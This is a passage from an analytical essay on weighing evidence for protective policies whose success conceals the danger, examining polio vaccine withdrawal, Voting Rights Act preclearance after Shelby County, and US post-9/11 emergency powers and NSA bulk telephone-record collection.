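The second claim also concerns the future, and ending the protection changes the conditions it describes. Suppose an infected child would infect five others if none were immune. An outbreak shrinks as long as fewer than one child in five is susceptible, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average. Suppose also that every child under five is immune on the day of the switch. Newborns replace about a fifth of this group each year, so if they get no protection against infection, a fifth of the group is susceptible after one year and outbreaks no longer shrink. After four years, 80% of the group is susceptible and each case leads to four more on average. The example ignores older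 children and the injected vaccine, but it shows how a virus that was dying out in 2016 could spread easily in 2020 while the certificate remained true.

Taken literally, the second claim would prevent any withdrawal, because nobody can rule out every source of virus. A workable version would accept that some outbreaks will occur and require evidence that countries can stop them before too many children become susceptible. Molodecky and Sutter propose a similar test for withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine. The programme would first have to show that it can end outbreaks within six months of classifying them as persistent, and eliminate persistent vaccine-derived virus of every type. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* now gives separate targets for certifying the end of wild type 1 virus (2027) and vaccine-derived type 2 (2029).

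### Was it only the execution that failed?

GPEI accepts that its safeguards fell short but defends the decision to switch as "based on the best available evidence at the time". It says immunity in some places was lower than estimated, vaccine was scarce and some campaigns were poor. On this view, the programme had a sound plan but carried it out badly.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. Pakistan and Syria showed that large, prompt campaigns could stop outbreaks after the switch. The planners also forecast fairly accurately how many outbreaks would begin with vaccine used before the switch, but they overestimated how well countries would contain them. Molodecky and Sutter name the failure to stop outbreaks as the main cause, and they still want to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine eventually.

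Their judgement on this point deserves some caution. Roland Sutter was responsible for the withdrawal policy at WHO until he retired at the end of 2019, so he had a reason to blame the later response more than the original decision. Natalia Molodecky had worked on the immunity estimates that informed that decision. But Sutter had publicly called the switch a success while at WHO, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, and the evaluation reversed that verdict.

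The reply does not justify going ahead in April 2016. The ability to respond to outbreaks was one of the programme's own conditions for the switch, so poor execution was a reason to wait. WHO's advisers had said in April 2015 that they would consider a delay only if the risk of continued vaccine-derived transmission looked high that October. They did not make a lack of injected vaccine a separate reason for delay, although the plan required that vaccine in every country.

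Waiting for a full supply of injected vaccine might have delayed the switch by about two years, because several of the countries without it did not introduce it until 2018. At the rates above, that delay could itself have led to 400 to 700 cases of paralysis, fewer than followed the switch in 2020–21 alone. But more injected vaccine would mainly have prevented paralysis, not spread. The delay would have been worthwhile only if the programme had also used the time to improve outbreak response, which it might not have done.

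Only one part of the defence holds up, the principle that a live vaccine should eventually be withdrawn once the wild virus has gone. The withdrawal plan had faults that better campaigns would not have fixed. It did not define failure, so nothing required a formal review when cases rose from 84 to 544. Manufacturers had already stopped producing type 2 vaccine in bulk, and strict rules on handling the virus made it harder to bring the old vaccine back.

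For the next withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter recommend continuing vaccine production, defining failure in advance, and making a final judgement after two years. They also suggest starting with low-risk regions, which would give the programme experience but lose some of the protection against exported virus that a simultaneous switch offers.

A review in 2018, two years after the withdrawal, could easily have reached the wrong verdict. Only four countries had known outbreaks then, and many children were still immune from the old vaccine. That immunity was fading quickly, but outbreaks take time to grow and spread, so the low number of cases was poor evidence of how safe the withdrawal had been. To notice the danger, reviewers would have had to measure how many children were susceptible and test sewage for the virus, as well as count cases of paralysis.

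## Voting Rights Act preclearance: the deterrence argument in court

From 1965 to 2013, parts of the United States could not change their voting rules without federal permission. Congress meant the requirement to last five years but renewed it four times. By 2012, Black turnout was higher than white turnout in five of the six states originally covered. Defenders said discrimination would return without the requirement. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered whether that was reason enough to keep it, and ended the system by five votes to four. Researchers have since compared the places that lost this protection with places that never had it.

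### Permission in advance

In the 1890s, Southern states began using literacy tests and other devices to stop Black citizens from voting. Lawsuits did little good, because officials replaced each banned device with a new one. Texas lost Supreme Court cases in 1927, 1944 and 1953 over successive versions of its whites-only primary elections.

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required covered states and counties to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any voting rule. They had to submit each change either to the Justice Department, which had 60 days to object, or to a federal court in Washington, and prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of restricting the vote because of race. Section 2 of the same Act bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide and has no end date, but somebody has to sue to enforce it, usually after the new rule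 is in use.

A formula in Section 4 determined which places needed preclearance. It originally covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and had registration or turnout below 50% for that year's presidential election. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the system in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), and the opinions in that case describe how Congress had extended it.

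| Year | Length | Change to the formula | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 years | Based on 1964 figures | |
| 1970 | 5 years | Added places by 1968 figures | Ban on literacy tests extended to the whole country |
| 1975 | 7 years | Added places by 1972 figures | Protection for language minorities |
| 1982 | 25 years | None | Easier exit for counties and towns |
| 2006 | 25 years | None | Wider grounds for refusing a change |

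These expiry dates, or sunset clauses, did make Congress look at the evidence. Before the 2006 renewal, its committees held 21 hearings and collected more than 15,000 pages of evidence. The House voted for renewal by 390 to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0. But Congress left the formula unchanged, so figures from 1964, 1968 and 1972 would have determined which places needed permission until 2031. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily observed that supporters had gathered evidence mainly to explain why the covered places should stay covered. They had paid less attention to why those places needed supervision and others did not, which turned out to be the weak point in court.

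A covered place could leave early through a procedure called bailout. Under the 1982 rules, it had to go ten years without using a banned test, having a voting change refused or losing a Section 2 lawsuit, and it had to show that it had worked to end the intimidation of voters. Nearly 200 places left, and from 1984 the Justice Department agreed to every application from an eligible place. Bailout was harder for a state, because a refusal to one of its counties also counted against the state. Courts could also put new places under supervision, as they did with New Mexico and Arkansas.

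Under the Act's bailout provision, a clean record counted as a reason to end federal supervision of a covered jurisdiction, even though deterrence might have produced that record. Congress therefore accepted that a covered jurisdiction could show it had changed.

### Roberts and the clean record

Shelby County, Alabama, was ineligible for bailout because the Attorney General had recently objected to voting changes proposed within the county. In 2010 it sued instead, arguing that both the formula and preclearance were unconstitutional.

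Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, first described how much had changed. His opinion included voter registration figures for the six states originally covered.

| State | Black registration, 1965 | Black registration, 2004 | White lead, 1965 (points) | White lead, 2004 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3% | 72.9% | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 64.2% | 35.2 | −0.7 |
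| Louisiana | 31.6% | 71.1% | 48.9 | 4.0 |
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 76.1% | 63.2 | −3.8 |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 71.1% | 38.4 | 3.3 |
| Virginia | 38.3% | 57.4% | 22.8 | 10.8 |

Roberts agreed that the Act deserved much of the credit. The law's defenders also argued that Section 5 was still deterring covered places from discriminating, and that they would start again without it. Roberts replied that this argument would make Section 5 "effectively immune from scrutiny", because defenders could attribute even the cleanest record to deterrence.

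This is a sound objection to a bare claim of deterrence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg accepted it in a footnote to her dissent, saying that an unsupported assertion about deterrence could not justify keeping a remedy forever. So none of the nine justices defended the unfalsifiable version of the argument. Ginsburg answered that Congress had evidence of deterrence, including testimony from people who had worked with local officials and seen the effect.

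The objection also weakens Roberts's evidence, because if deterrence could explain the near-equal registration rates, those rates cannot show that officials would behave well without it. But Roberts did not think he had to show that. Much of his disagreement with Ginsburg was about which side had the burden of proof, and that side would lose if its only evidence were a record of few violations. Roberts put the burden on the federal government, which had to justify an extraordinary power over some states by "current needs". Ginsburg asked only whether Congress could rationally have thought that preclearance was still appropriate.

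Roberts struck down the formula mainly because it relied on outdated criteria. It selected states by their use of literacy tests, which had been illegal everywhere for forty years, and by participation figures from the same period. Those criteria could not show where discrimination was most likely to return, whatever was holding it back in 2006. Ginsburg replied that Alabama's recent conduct would justify covering it under any sensible formula. Roberts answered that a driver stopped under a policy of stopping all red-haired drivers could still challenge the policy, even if his licence turned out to have expired.

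Critics of preclearance thought Congress had stopped weighing its burdens. A covered state waited months or years to use a law that an uncovered neighbour could pass and use at once. In a statement published by the Cato Institute, a constitutional lawyer argued that Section 5 had outlived its purpose and was perpetuating the race-based political decisions it was meant to stop. Issacharoff (2015), who was friendlier to the Act, wrote in *Voting Rights at 50* that the work of enfranchisement "had largely been done", though not entirely, through the dramatic early effects of Sections 4 and 5.

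The ruling removed only the formula and left Congress free to write another. But preclearance depended on the formula, and Congress has not replaced it, as the Ashbrook Center's *The Callais Supreme Court Decision and the Voting Rights Act* notes.

### Ginsburg's umbrella

Ginsburg wrote that ending preclearance while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". The comparison assumes that jurisdictions would still try to discriminate, but a lack of discrimination under preclearance cannot show whether they would. Ginsburg relied mainly on the changes that the Justice Department had blocked as evidence that the threat remained.

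In 2001 the mayor and the all-white board of aldermen in Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates had entered. The Justice Department made them hold it, and the town elected its first Black mayor and three Black aldermen. In 2008 Calera, a city in Shelby County itself, proposed a map that eliminated its only majority-Black district. The department objected, but the city held an election under it anyway, and the district's Black councilman lost his seat. The department had to go to court to get the district restored.

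These cases are precursors, like the blocked attacks that governments cite to defend counter-terrorism powers, and officials with no wish to discriminate would be unlikely to produce them. An objection did not always mean that a change would have done harm, since the covered jurisdiction had to prove that the change was not discriminatory. But Congress found that most objections included a finding of discriminatory intent.

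Ginsburg also compared discrimination inside and outside the covered places using evidence that did not depend on preclearance decisions. People anywhere in the country could sue under Section 2, so the number of successful suits gave a rough measure of discrimination in both. A study of suits from 1982 to 2004 found that the covered places had less than 25% of the population but 56% of the successful suits, making such suits nearly four times as common per person there as in the rest of the country. Ginsburg pointed out that preclearance should have made suits rarer in the covered places, by stopping the worst changes before anyone could sue over them.

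Judge Stephen Williams had identified a weakness in this comparison when the case was in a lower court. He separated the figures by state and found that the five worst uncovered places had worse records than eight of the covered ones. Arizona and Alaska, both covered, had not lost a reported case in 24 years. Williams conceded that a narrower formula, covering Alabama and a handful of others, "might be defensible". The lawsuit evidence therefore supports continued supervision of some places, but not the list that Congress kept.

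Ginsburg was less convincing about how much evidence a renewal should need. She warned of a catch-22 in which opponents could call the law unnecessary if little discrimination remained, while persistent discrimination would suggest that the law had failed and give little reason to renew it. She concluded that courts should expect a weaker record at renewal than when Congress first passed the law. Applied repeatedly, that rule would lower the standard each time the law succeeded, which is close to what Roberts feared. Blocked voting changes are a better answer to the catch-22, because a working preclearance system produces them for as long as officials keep trying to discriminate.

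### Why objections fell

Roberts noted that the Justice Department objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of Section 5, but only 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Ginsburg instead cited the total number of objections, which was 490 between 1965 and the 1982 renewal and 626 between 1982 and 2004. Her figures average a little under thirty a year in both periods.

Both sets of figures can be right because covered places were submitting far more changes. Komisarchik and White (2025), in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, report that the department reviewed 556,268 changes in total, about 400,000 of them between 1982 and 2005, so at most about 156,000 date from before 1982. Places had to submit every change, including harmless ones. A large increase in harmless submissions lowers the percentage even if officials behave no better, so Roberts's figures exaggerate the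 decline.

Ginsburg's totals, on the other hand, don't show a real decline in objections. Komisarchik and White cite a count of just 76 objections from 2000 to 2012, or about six a year, so at least 550 of Ginsburg's 626 must have come before 2000, at about thirty a year. By the time the Court heard the case, objections had fallen by about four-fifths in number as well as in percentage terms.

A change in the law may explain part of the fall. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the department could refuse a redistricting plan only if its purpose or effect was to make minority voters worse off than before. A plan designed to keep them as weak as they already were could pass. Congress reversed this in 2006, but the total of 76 is too low for objections to have returned to thirty a year after that, so the ruling cannot be the whole explanation.

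The remaining decline could mean that officials no longer wanted to discriminate, or that they had learned what the Justice Department would refuse. Ginsburg had some evidence for the second explanation. Covered places altered or withdrew more than 800 proposals after the department asked for more information, and many consulted it informally before submitting proposals. But these facts cannot show how many more discriminatory rules officials would have proposed without preclearance.

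Places that had bailed out might have helped to answer that question, because they were no longer under supervision, but neither opinion reports how they behaved afterwards. Only places with clean records could leave, so the sample would have been biased towards places less likely to discriminate. A return to discrimination even among them would have been strong evidence for deterrence.

### What officials did after 2013

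Within 24 hours of the ruling, the Texas attorney general announced that the state's voter identification law, which had been on hold under federal review, would take effect immediately. North Carolina soon passed a law that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck that law down under Section 2, finding that it targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision".

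Komisarchik and White tested whether such cases were part of a wider pattern. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (after − before in formerly covered places) − (after − before in other places)

The subtraction removes national trends that affected both groups equally. It isolates the effect of the ruling only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups had followed similar trends in most respects before 2013.

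Photo identification laws became 44 percentage points more common in the nine formerly covered states than this comparison would predict, equivalent to about four extra states. Preclearance had clearly held back some of these laws, although the Justice Department had approved Georgia's. Evidence about local officials is weaker. Formerly covered counties seemed to remove about an extra 2.3% of registered voters from the rolls, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. They also had slightly more poll workers per voter than expected, mainly because of the unusual election of 2020.

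Two experiments that Komisarchik and White describe bear more directly on deterrence. In 2012 White and other colleagues tested how local election officials answered questions from voters of different ethnic groups. They found discrimination across the country but not in places under preclearance, even though Section 5 did not cover answers to letters and emails. When other researchers ran a similar study after the 2013 ruling, the formerly covered places no longer looked different from the rest. The two studies may differ by chance, but their results are what one would expect if federal supervision had restrained officials until it ended. Researchers could test the deterrence claim because it predicted that behaviour would get worse after supervision ended.

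### The dispute over turnout

The main fear in 2013 was that fewer Black and Hispanic citizens would vote. Komisarchik and White calculated registration and turnout rates for each county by dividing voter counts from commercial voter-roll records by census estimates of eligible citizens. They compared about 900 formerly covered counties with the rest of the country before the ruling, in elections from 2008 to 2012, and after it, from 2014 to 2020.

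They found that the gap between Black and white turnout widened by 0.7 percentage points relative to other counties, with a standard error of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from a widening of about 2.3 points to a narrowing of about 0.9. The registration gap widened by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.0. If anything, turnout rose among Black, Hispanic and white citizens relative to other places. These results rule out a collapse in Black voting, but not a fall of a point or two, which could decide a close election.

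In a working paper, Morris and Miller (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that the ruling significantly widened the gap between Black and white participation. The results seem to differ mainly because Morris and Miller gave every county the same weight, while Komisarchik and White gave more weight to counties with more Black citizens. Suppose the gap stays the same in a county with 100,000 eligible Black voters but widens by 5 points in nine counties with 1,000 each. The average widening is 4.5 points if every county counts equally, but only 0.4 points if counties are weighted by their number of eligible Black voters.

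Weighting by population gives a better estimate of how many fewer votes were cast because of the ruling. It also reduces the effect of errors in small counties, where researchers often have to guess voters' race from their names and neighbourhoods. But unweighted figures still matter for judging preclearance, which supervised thousands of small governments such as Kilmichael's. If many small counties treated Black voters worse after 2013, that would be a reason for supervision even if few people lived there. Morris and Miller also included 2022, and their results for the later years were worse.

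The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group that opposed the 2013 ruling, has often compared turnout before and after it. Morris worked on several of these comparisons, which showed that in some formerly covered states the gap between Black and white turnout was considerably larger in 2020 than in 2012. The Brennan Center's *Finishing Off Voting Rights Act, Supreme Court Declares Racism Over — Again* (2026) maintains that the gap is still growing. Such comparisons are good evidence against the claim that the gap has closed, but much weaker evidence of the ruling's effect, because the gap may also have grown in places that never needed preclearance. The choice of 2012 as the starting point also matters, because Barack Obama was on the ballot that year and Black turnout was unusually high.

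### Harm that turnout does not measure

Access to the ballot was the smaller part of preclearance. After 1969, preclearance also covered vote dilution, which means arranging elections so that a group's votes count for less. Only about 8% of the changes the Justice Department reviewed concerned registration procedures, and only five of its 76 objections between 2000 and 2012 did.

Suppose 40% of a town's voters are Black and the town elects five council members from five districts, two of which have Black majorities. If people vote strictly along racial lines, Black voters choose two members. If the town switches to electing all five in a town-wide vote, the white majority chooses all of them, even though voting is as easy as before and turnout may not change. Charleston County, South Carolina, proposed this kind of switch for its school board in 2003, after Black members first won a majority,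 but the Justice Department blocked it.

Real barriers to voting can also exist without showing up in turnout figures. Komisarchik and White cite estimates that only 0.3% to 0.45% of voters vote without identification. Even if a strict law stopped all of them, total turnout would fall by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be too small to detect in a study with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Turnout figures also don't reflect the burden on someone who takes a day off work to get an identity card and then votes. Campaigns to get people to the polls might have hidden some losses, although the available evidence suggests that any such effect was small.

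The limited evidence on vote dilution since 2013 is fairly reassuring. Formerly covered counties were not detectably less likely to have a Black member of Congress, and Stephanopoulos and colleagues (2023) found that new district maps there did not reduce minority representation. City councils and school boards, the source of several of Ginsburg's examples, are harder to study.

### The second protection weakens

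These studies also cover a period when Black voters had lost only one of their two main protections. They could still sue under Section 2, as the plaintiffs in North Carolina did. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that option. In 2021 it upheld two Arizona voting rules against a Section 2 challenge, though in 2023 it sided with Black voters challenging Alabama's congressional map.

On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court struck down a map that gave Louisiana a second majority-Black congressional district. The state had drawn the map after losing a Section 2 case over an earlier one. According to OPB's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an unconstitutional racial gerrymander* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that Section 2 had never required the second district and so could not justify using race to draw it. In *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026), Pamela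 Karlan argues that Section 2 now forbids vote dilution only when it is deliberate. She had filed a brief defending preclearance in 2013, so her alarm is not surprising, but intent is much harder to prove than effect.

The majority's reasoning resembled Roberts's. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* lists "vast social change", particularly in the South, as the first of four developments that Alito cited. Alito also noted that Black and white voters turned out at equal rates in two of the five most recent presidential elections. Those were presumably the 2008 and 2012 elections, when preclearance was still in force, in which case they are not evidence of how turnout would compare without it.

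*Callais* had an early effect in Mississippi, where Black voters had won a Section 2 case in 2025 over the districts for electing the state supreme court. Special elections under a fairer map were supposed to follow, but the ruling undid that victory (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). An election-law expert quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thinks the results of the November 2026 midterms may have softened the ruling's immediate political effect but not its long-term consequences for minority representation. Turnout figures alone cannot show whether that is right, because Black voters in Mississippi could turn out in the same numbers under either map and still elect different judges.

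## United States counter-terrorism powers after 2001

On 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency. Presidents have renewed it annually 25 times, giving almost no evidence for doing so, and it is still in force. The National Security Agency also began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Officials defended that programme with a list of successes. Outsiders checked the list, and Congress replaced the programme in 2015.

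### Twenty-five renewals

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because a Senate committee had found four earlier emergencies still in force, the oldest from the bank failures of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, a rule that President Trump restated in a 2025 message archived by the American Presidency Project. The president, who holds the emergency powers, can therefore renew them alone despite this sunset clause.

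The Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. At first the two houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court ruled against such arrangements in 1983, Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

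For about four decades, neither house of Congress voted on ending any emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the one Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override the veto. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before the administration had planned to. By September 2026 the National Emergencies Act had called for about fifty reviews of the 2001 emergency, but neither house appears to have voted on ending it.

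Presidents give brief reasons for renewing the emergency. In 2025 Trump, in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*, told Congress that the threat behind the 2001 declaration "continues". Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reports that Trump gave the same reason a year later in almost the same words. Biden was also brief when he renewed a companion emergency, which Bush declared on 23 September 2001 and which lets the government impose sanctions on people and groups it lists as terrorists. His renewal, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2021), describes the threat in much the same terms as Trump's renewal four years later.

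In these documents, both presidents asserted that the threat remained. Neither used the prevention paradox, because neither credited the emergency powers with preventing attacks. The claim that the threat remained could be tested, but neither president indicated what would show that it had ended or how the powers helped against it.

The threat has also changed. Lachter (2026) reports in *America built a fortress after 9/11* that the FBI now ranks people who are radicalised online and act alone as the greatest terrorist danger, in place of al-Qaeda's complex plots. The main power under the 2001 declaration is to call up reservists, which helped to fight wars in Afghanistan and Iraq but is little use against a lone attacker in a rented truck. Presidents have found other uses for it. In 2017 Trump widened the power to recall retired officers because, the Pentagon said, the Air Force was short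 of pilots.

Long emergencies are common. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026, starting with the one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Trump renewed that one in November 2026 because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026). A late renewal does not necessarily end an emergency in practice. A second emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing it.

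Presidents have ended many other national emergencies, often after a visible change. The emergency over Nicaragua ended in 1990, after its government lost an election, and the one over Haiti ended in 1994, as its elected president returned from exile. Terrorism in general has no government whose replacement could mark its end, so a president who wanted to end the 2001 emergency would have to choose a standard.

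### Fifty-four events and twelve cases

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court interpreted it as allowing the NSA to collect the calling records of most Americans. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what people said. The court renewed its permission about every ninety days, and the NSA kept the records for five years.

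An NSA analyst who had reasonable grounds to link a phone number to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 different contacts, these three steps would reach about a million numbers. The NSA argued that it could search faster, deeper and more broadly with the records ready than by asking telephone companies for them case by case.

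In June 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the press. Intelligence officials then listed 54 events to which Section 215 or Section 702, a separate law for intercepting foreigners' messages, had "contributed". Politicians and officials soon called these 54 thwarted plots. That October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed in a Senate hearing that not all of them were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

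Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) examines these 12 using classified files and briefings. The Board is an independent agency with five members, no more than three from the same party. For each case, its members asked what investigators had gained from the records and whether they could have gained it with narrower requests. They sorted the results into seven overlapping categories.

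| What the records did | Cases | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 | Some value, but doubtful grounds for collecting everyone's records |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Nearly always repeated what the FBI had found independently |
| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
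| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 | |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 | |

The best-known success was stopping the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails in which an unknown person urgently asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He gave up the plan after learning that he was being watched. The only concrete contribution from the telephone records was the number of an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about and did not arrest until the following January.

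In two other publicised cases, the NSA likewise passed telephone numbers to the FBI, but the FBI had obtained the same information by other means. One case concerned a plan, still in its very early stages, to attack the New York Stock Exchange. The other concerned David Headley, who had helped to organise the 2008 attack on Mumbai and was plotting against a Danish newspaper.

The strongest example of the usefulness of the NSA's bulk telephone records programme involved no planned attack. In 2007 the NSA linked a phone number it was monitoring in Somalia to one in San Diego, which the FBI traced to Basaaly Moalin. He and three other men were later convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist organisation. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number was already connected to its open investigations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought that agents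 might well have noticed him without the programme, but acknowledged that ordinary methods could have been slower or less likely to succeed.

In 2020 a federal appeals court reviewed Moalin's conviction and ruled that the bulk collection of telephone records had been illegal. The judges still upheld the conviction because they found that the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. They added that any different impression given by officials' public statements did not match the classified file.

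The strength of the five negative findings as evidence depended on what share of call records the database covered. In February 2014 officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA was collecting less than 30% of American call records, largely because mobile phone use had grown. With 30% coverage, a search would miss a single call to the United States seven times out of ten, so finding nothing would multiply the odds that there had been no call by only about 1.4.

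### An alarm that had not gone off

Some officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the programme was like a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has yet broken in. The Board's majority answered that there had been attempted attacks. The programme gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

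Three misses are substantial evidence that the programme did not detect such plots reliably. If the chances of detecting each plot were independent, a programme that detected 80% of them would miss all three only 0.8% of the time, while one that detected 20% would do so about half the time. A list of misses alone could mislead because it omits any plots the programme stopped, but the Board also looked for those and found none. The programme might still have helped one day, though whether that chance justified the intrusion on privacy is a separate question.

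Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. The majority replied that the government already had the safe house's number and could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist.

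Three members concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis and should end. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented, though they agreed to immediate limits, including shorter storage and tracing contacts two steps out instead of three. Brand thought the intrusion was small because analysts looked at very few of the records. She argued that the programme's usefulness "may not be fully realized" until another large plot. Cook thought the majority gave too much weight to stopping specific attacks and too little to checking other intelligence, setting priorities and gaining "peace of mind".

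Brand's defence comes close to the circular reasoning that keeps a mandate going forever, because years without a large plot could not count against the programme. But she also wanted the government to review the programme regularly, with the Board's involvement, and ask whether newer tools had made it unnecessary, which could have ended it. Cook asked the agencies to develop measures of a programme's value, and accepted that the government had not yet shown that this programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

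### The successor

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left call records with the telephone companies. The NSA could obtain the records of a suspect's contacts, and of their contacts, with a court order. Bulk collection stopped on 29 November. Three days later a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and some politicians blamed the end of bulk collection. But the couple had prepared while the program was still running, and nobody has shown that it produced any warning about them.

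In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records from the new programme because telephone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down early the next year. A later report by the Board, described in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *$100M NSA effort generates few leads*, found that the programme, which cost about $100 million in total, had produced only two intelligence reports that gave the FBI new information. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation whose outcome is secret.

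Even so, the Trump administration asked Congress to extend the law that authorised the programme. The Project On Government Oversight's *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance* says the NSA kept asserting that the programme had been valuable but would not say whether it had helped discover or disrupt any threat. The group campaigns against such secrecy, but the Board's findings support its complaint. Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020.

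### Who counts the blocked plots

A blocked plot is a precursor to an attack, so it could provide the evidence to settle the dispute between a mandate's defenders and its critics. The Justice Department's objections to voting changes provided similar evidence in the dispute over preclearance, but lawyers and scholars could read them. With blocked plots, an intelligence agency decides what counts as a plot, which tool gets credit for stopping it, and whether outsiders may see the file.

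This control can make a count of successes almost useless as evidence. If an agency would announce about fifty successes whether or not a programme was useful, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's view of the programme. A review of the underlying cases can be more informative. If it would find at least one essential contribution 90% of the time when the programme mattered and 10% when it did not, finding none would multiply the odds that the programme did not matter by nine.

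The agencies' control over the list strengthened the Board's negative finding in one respect, because officials had chosen the twelve cases to defend the programme and had every reason to include their best. The method still had weaknesses. The Board devised the seven categories while studying the cases instead of beforehand, and it had to judge from files what the FBI would have found without the records.

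The review also came late. Congress had created the Board in its independent form in 2007, but all its seats were empty from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman, the only full-time member, took office days before Snowden's revelations, and the Board still had only two permanent staff in January 2014. For most of the programme's life, no working board could test the NSA's claims, and Snowden's leak led senators to ask for the review. The question of who holds the evidence also arises when companies test the safety of their own AI models.

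Even a real plot may not be an attack prevented. Someone estimating the number of attacks a programme prevented has to multiply three quantities:

attacks prevented = plots × chance each would have succeeded × chance nothing else would have stopped it

If a programme helped to block fifty plots that each had a 10% chance of success, about five would have succeeded had nothing stopped them. If other methods would have stopped half of those, the programme prevented two or three attacks.

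Some plots would barely have existed without the investigators. In the Newburgh case of 2009, an FBI informant offered a poor man in New York State $250,000 to attack synagogues and military aircraft, and the FBI supplied fake weapons. The trial judge said that only the government could have made him a terrorist. Juries still convicted defendants in such cases, and appeal judges upheld the convictions. Some of the people caught in stings might also have found a real accomplice later. Zazi's case was much stronger evidence of danger, because he had trained with al-Qaeda and was preparing his own explosives.

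### Mueller's argument and the reply

The political scientist John Mueller thinks officials greatly exaggerated the threat of terrorism. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, he pointed out that there had been no major attack in the United States for five years, despite repeated official warnings that one was coming. Attacking a shopping centre or derailing a train is not difficult, and thousands of people cross the border illegally. He argued that if the country contained many capable terrorists, some would have struck, so the most reasonable explanation was that it contained few or none.

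John Mueller's argument is better than the bare claim that quiet proves there was no threat. Guards and scanners at airports cannot explain why nobody attacked unguarded shopping centres, so the quiet there is informative. Intelligence work and border controls could explain it, but Mueller thought they would have had to be almost perfect. He also cited an internal 2005 report in which the FBI admitted that its agents had not identified a single hidden al-Qaeda cell in the country after more than three years of looking. That year the FBI's director told senators that he was very concerned about "what we are not seeing". He was right that a search can miss things, but its failure should have made him somewhat less worried about hidden cells, just as the absence of sabotage should have made General DeWitt less worried in 1942.

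Defenders of the security effort reply that deterrence and disruption leave few traces. Someone who decides that an attack is too risky does not usually report the decision. In September 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, made a related point when he warned Congress against "complacency" (Elkind and Brennan, 2026, *Top House chairman warns Congress against 'complacency' 25 years after 9/11*). Complacency is a real danger if the protection is working, but the warning would sound equally sensible if it were not, so it is not evidence either way.

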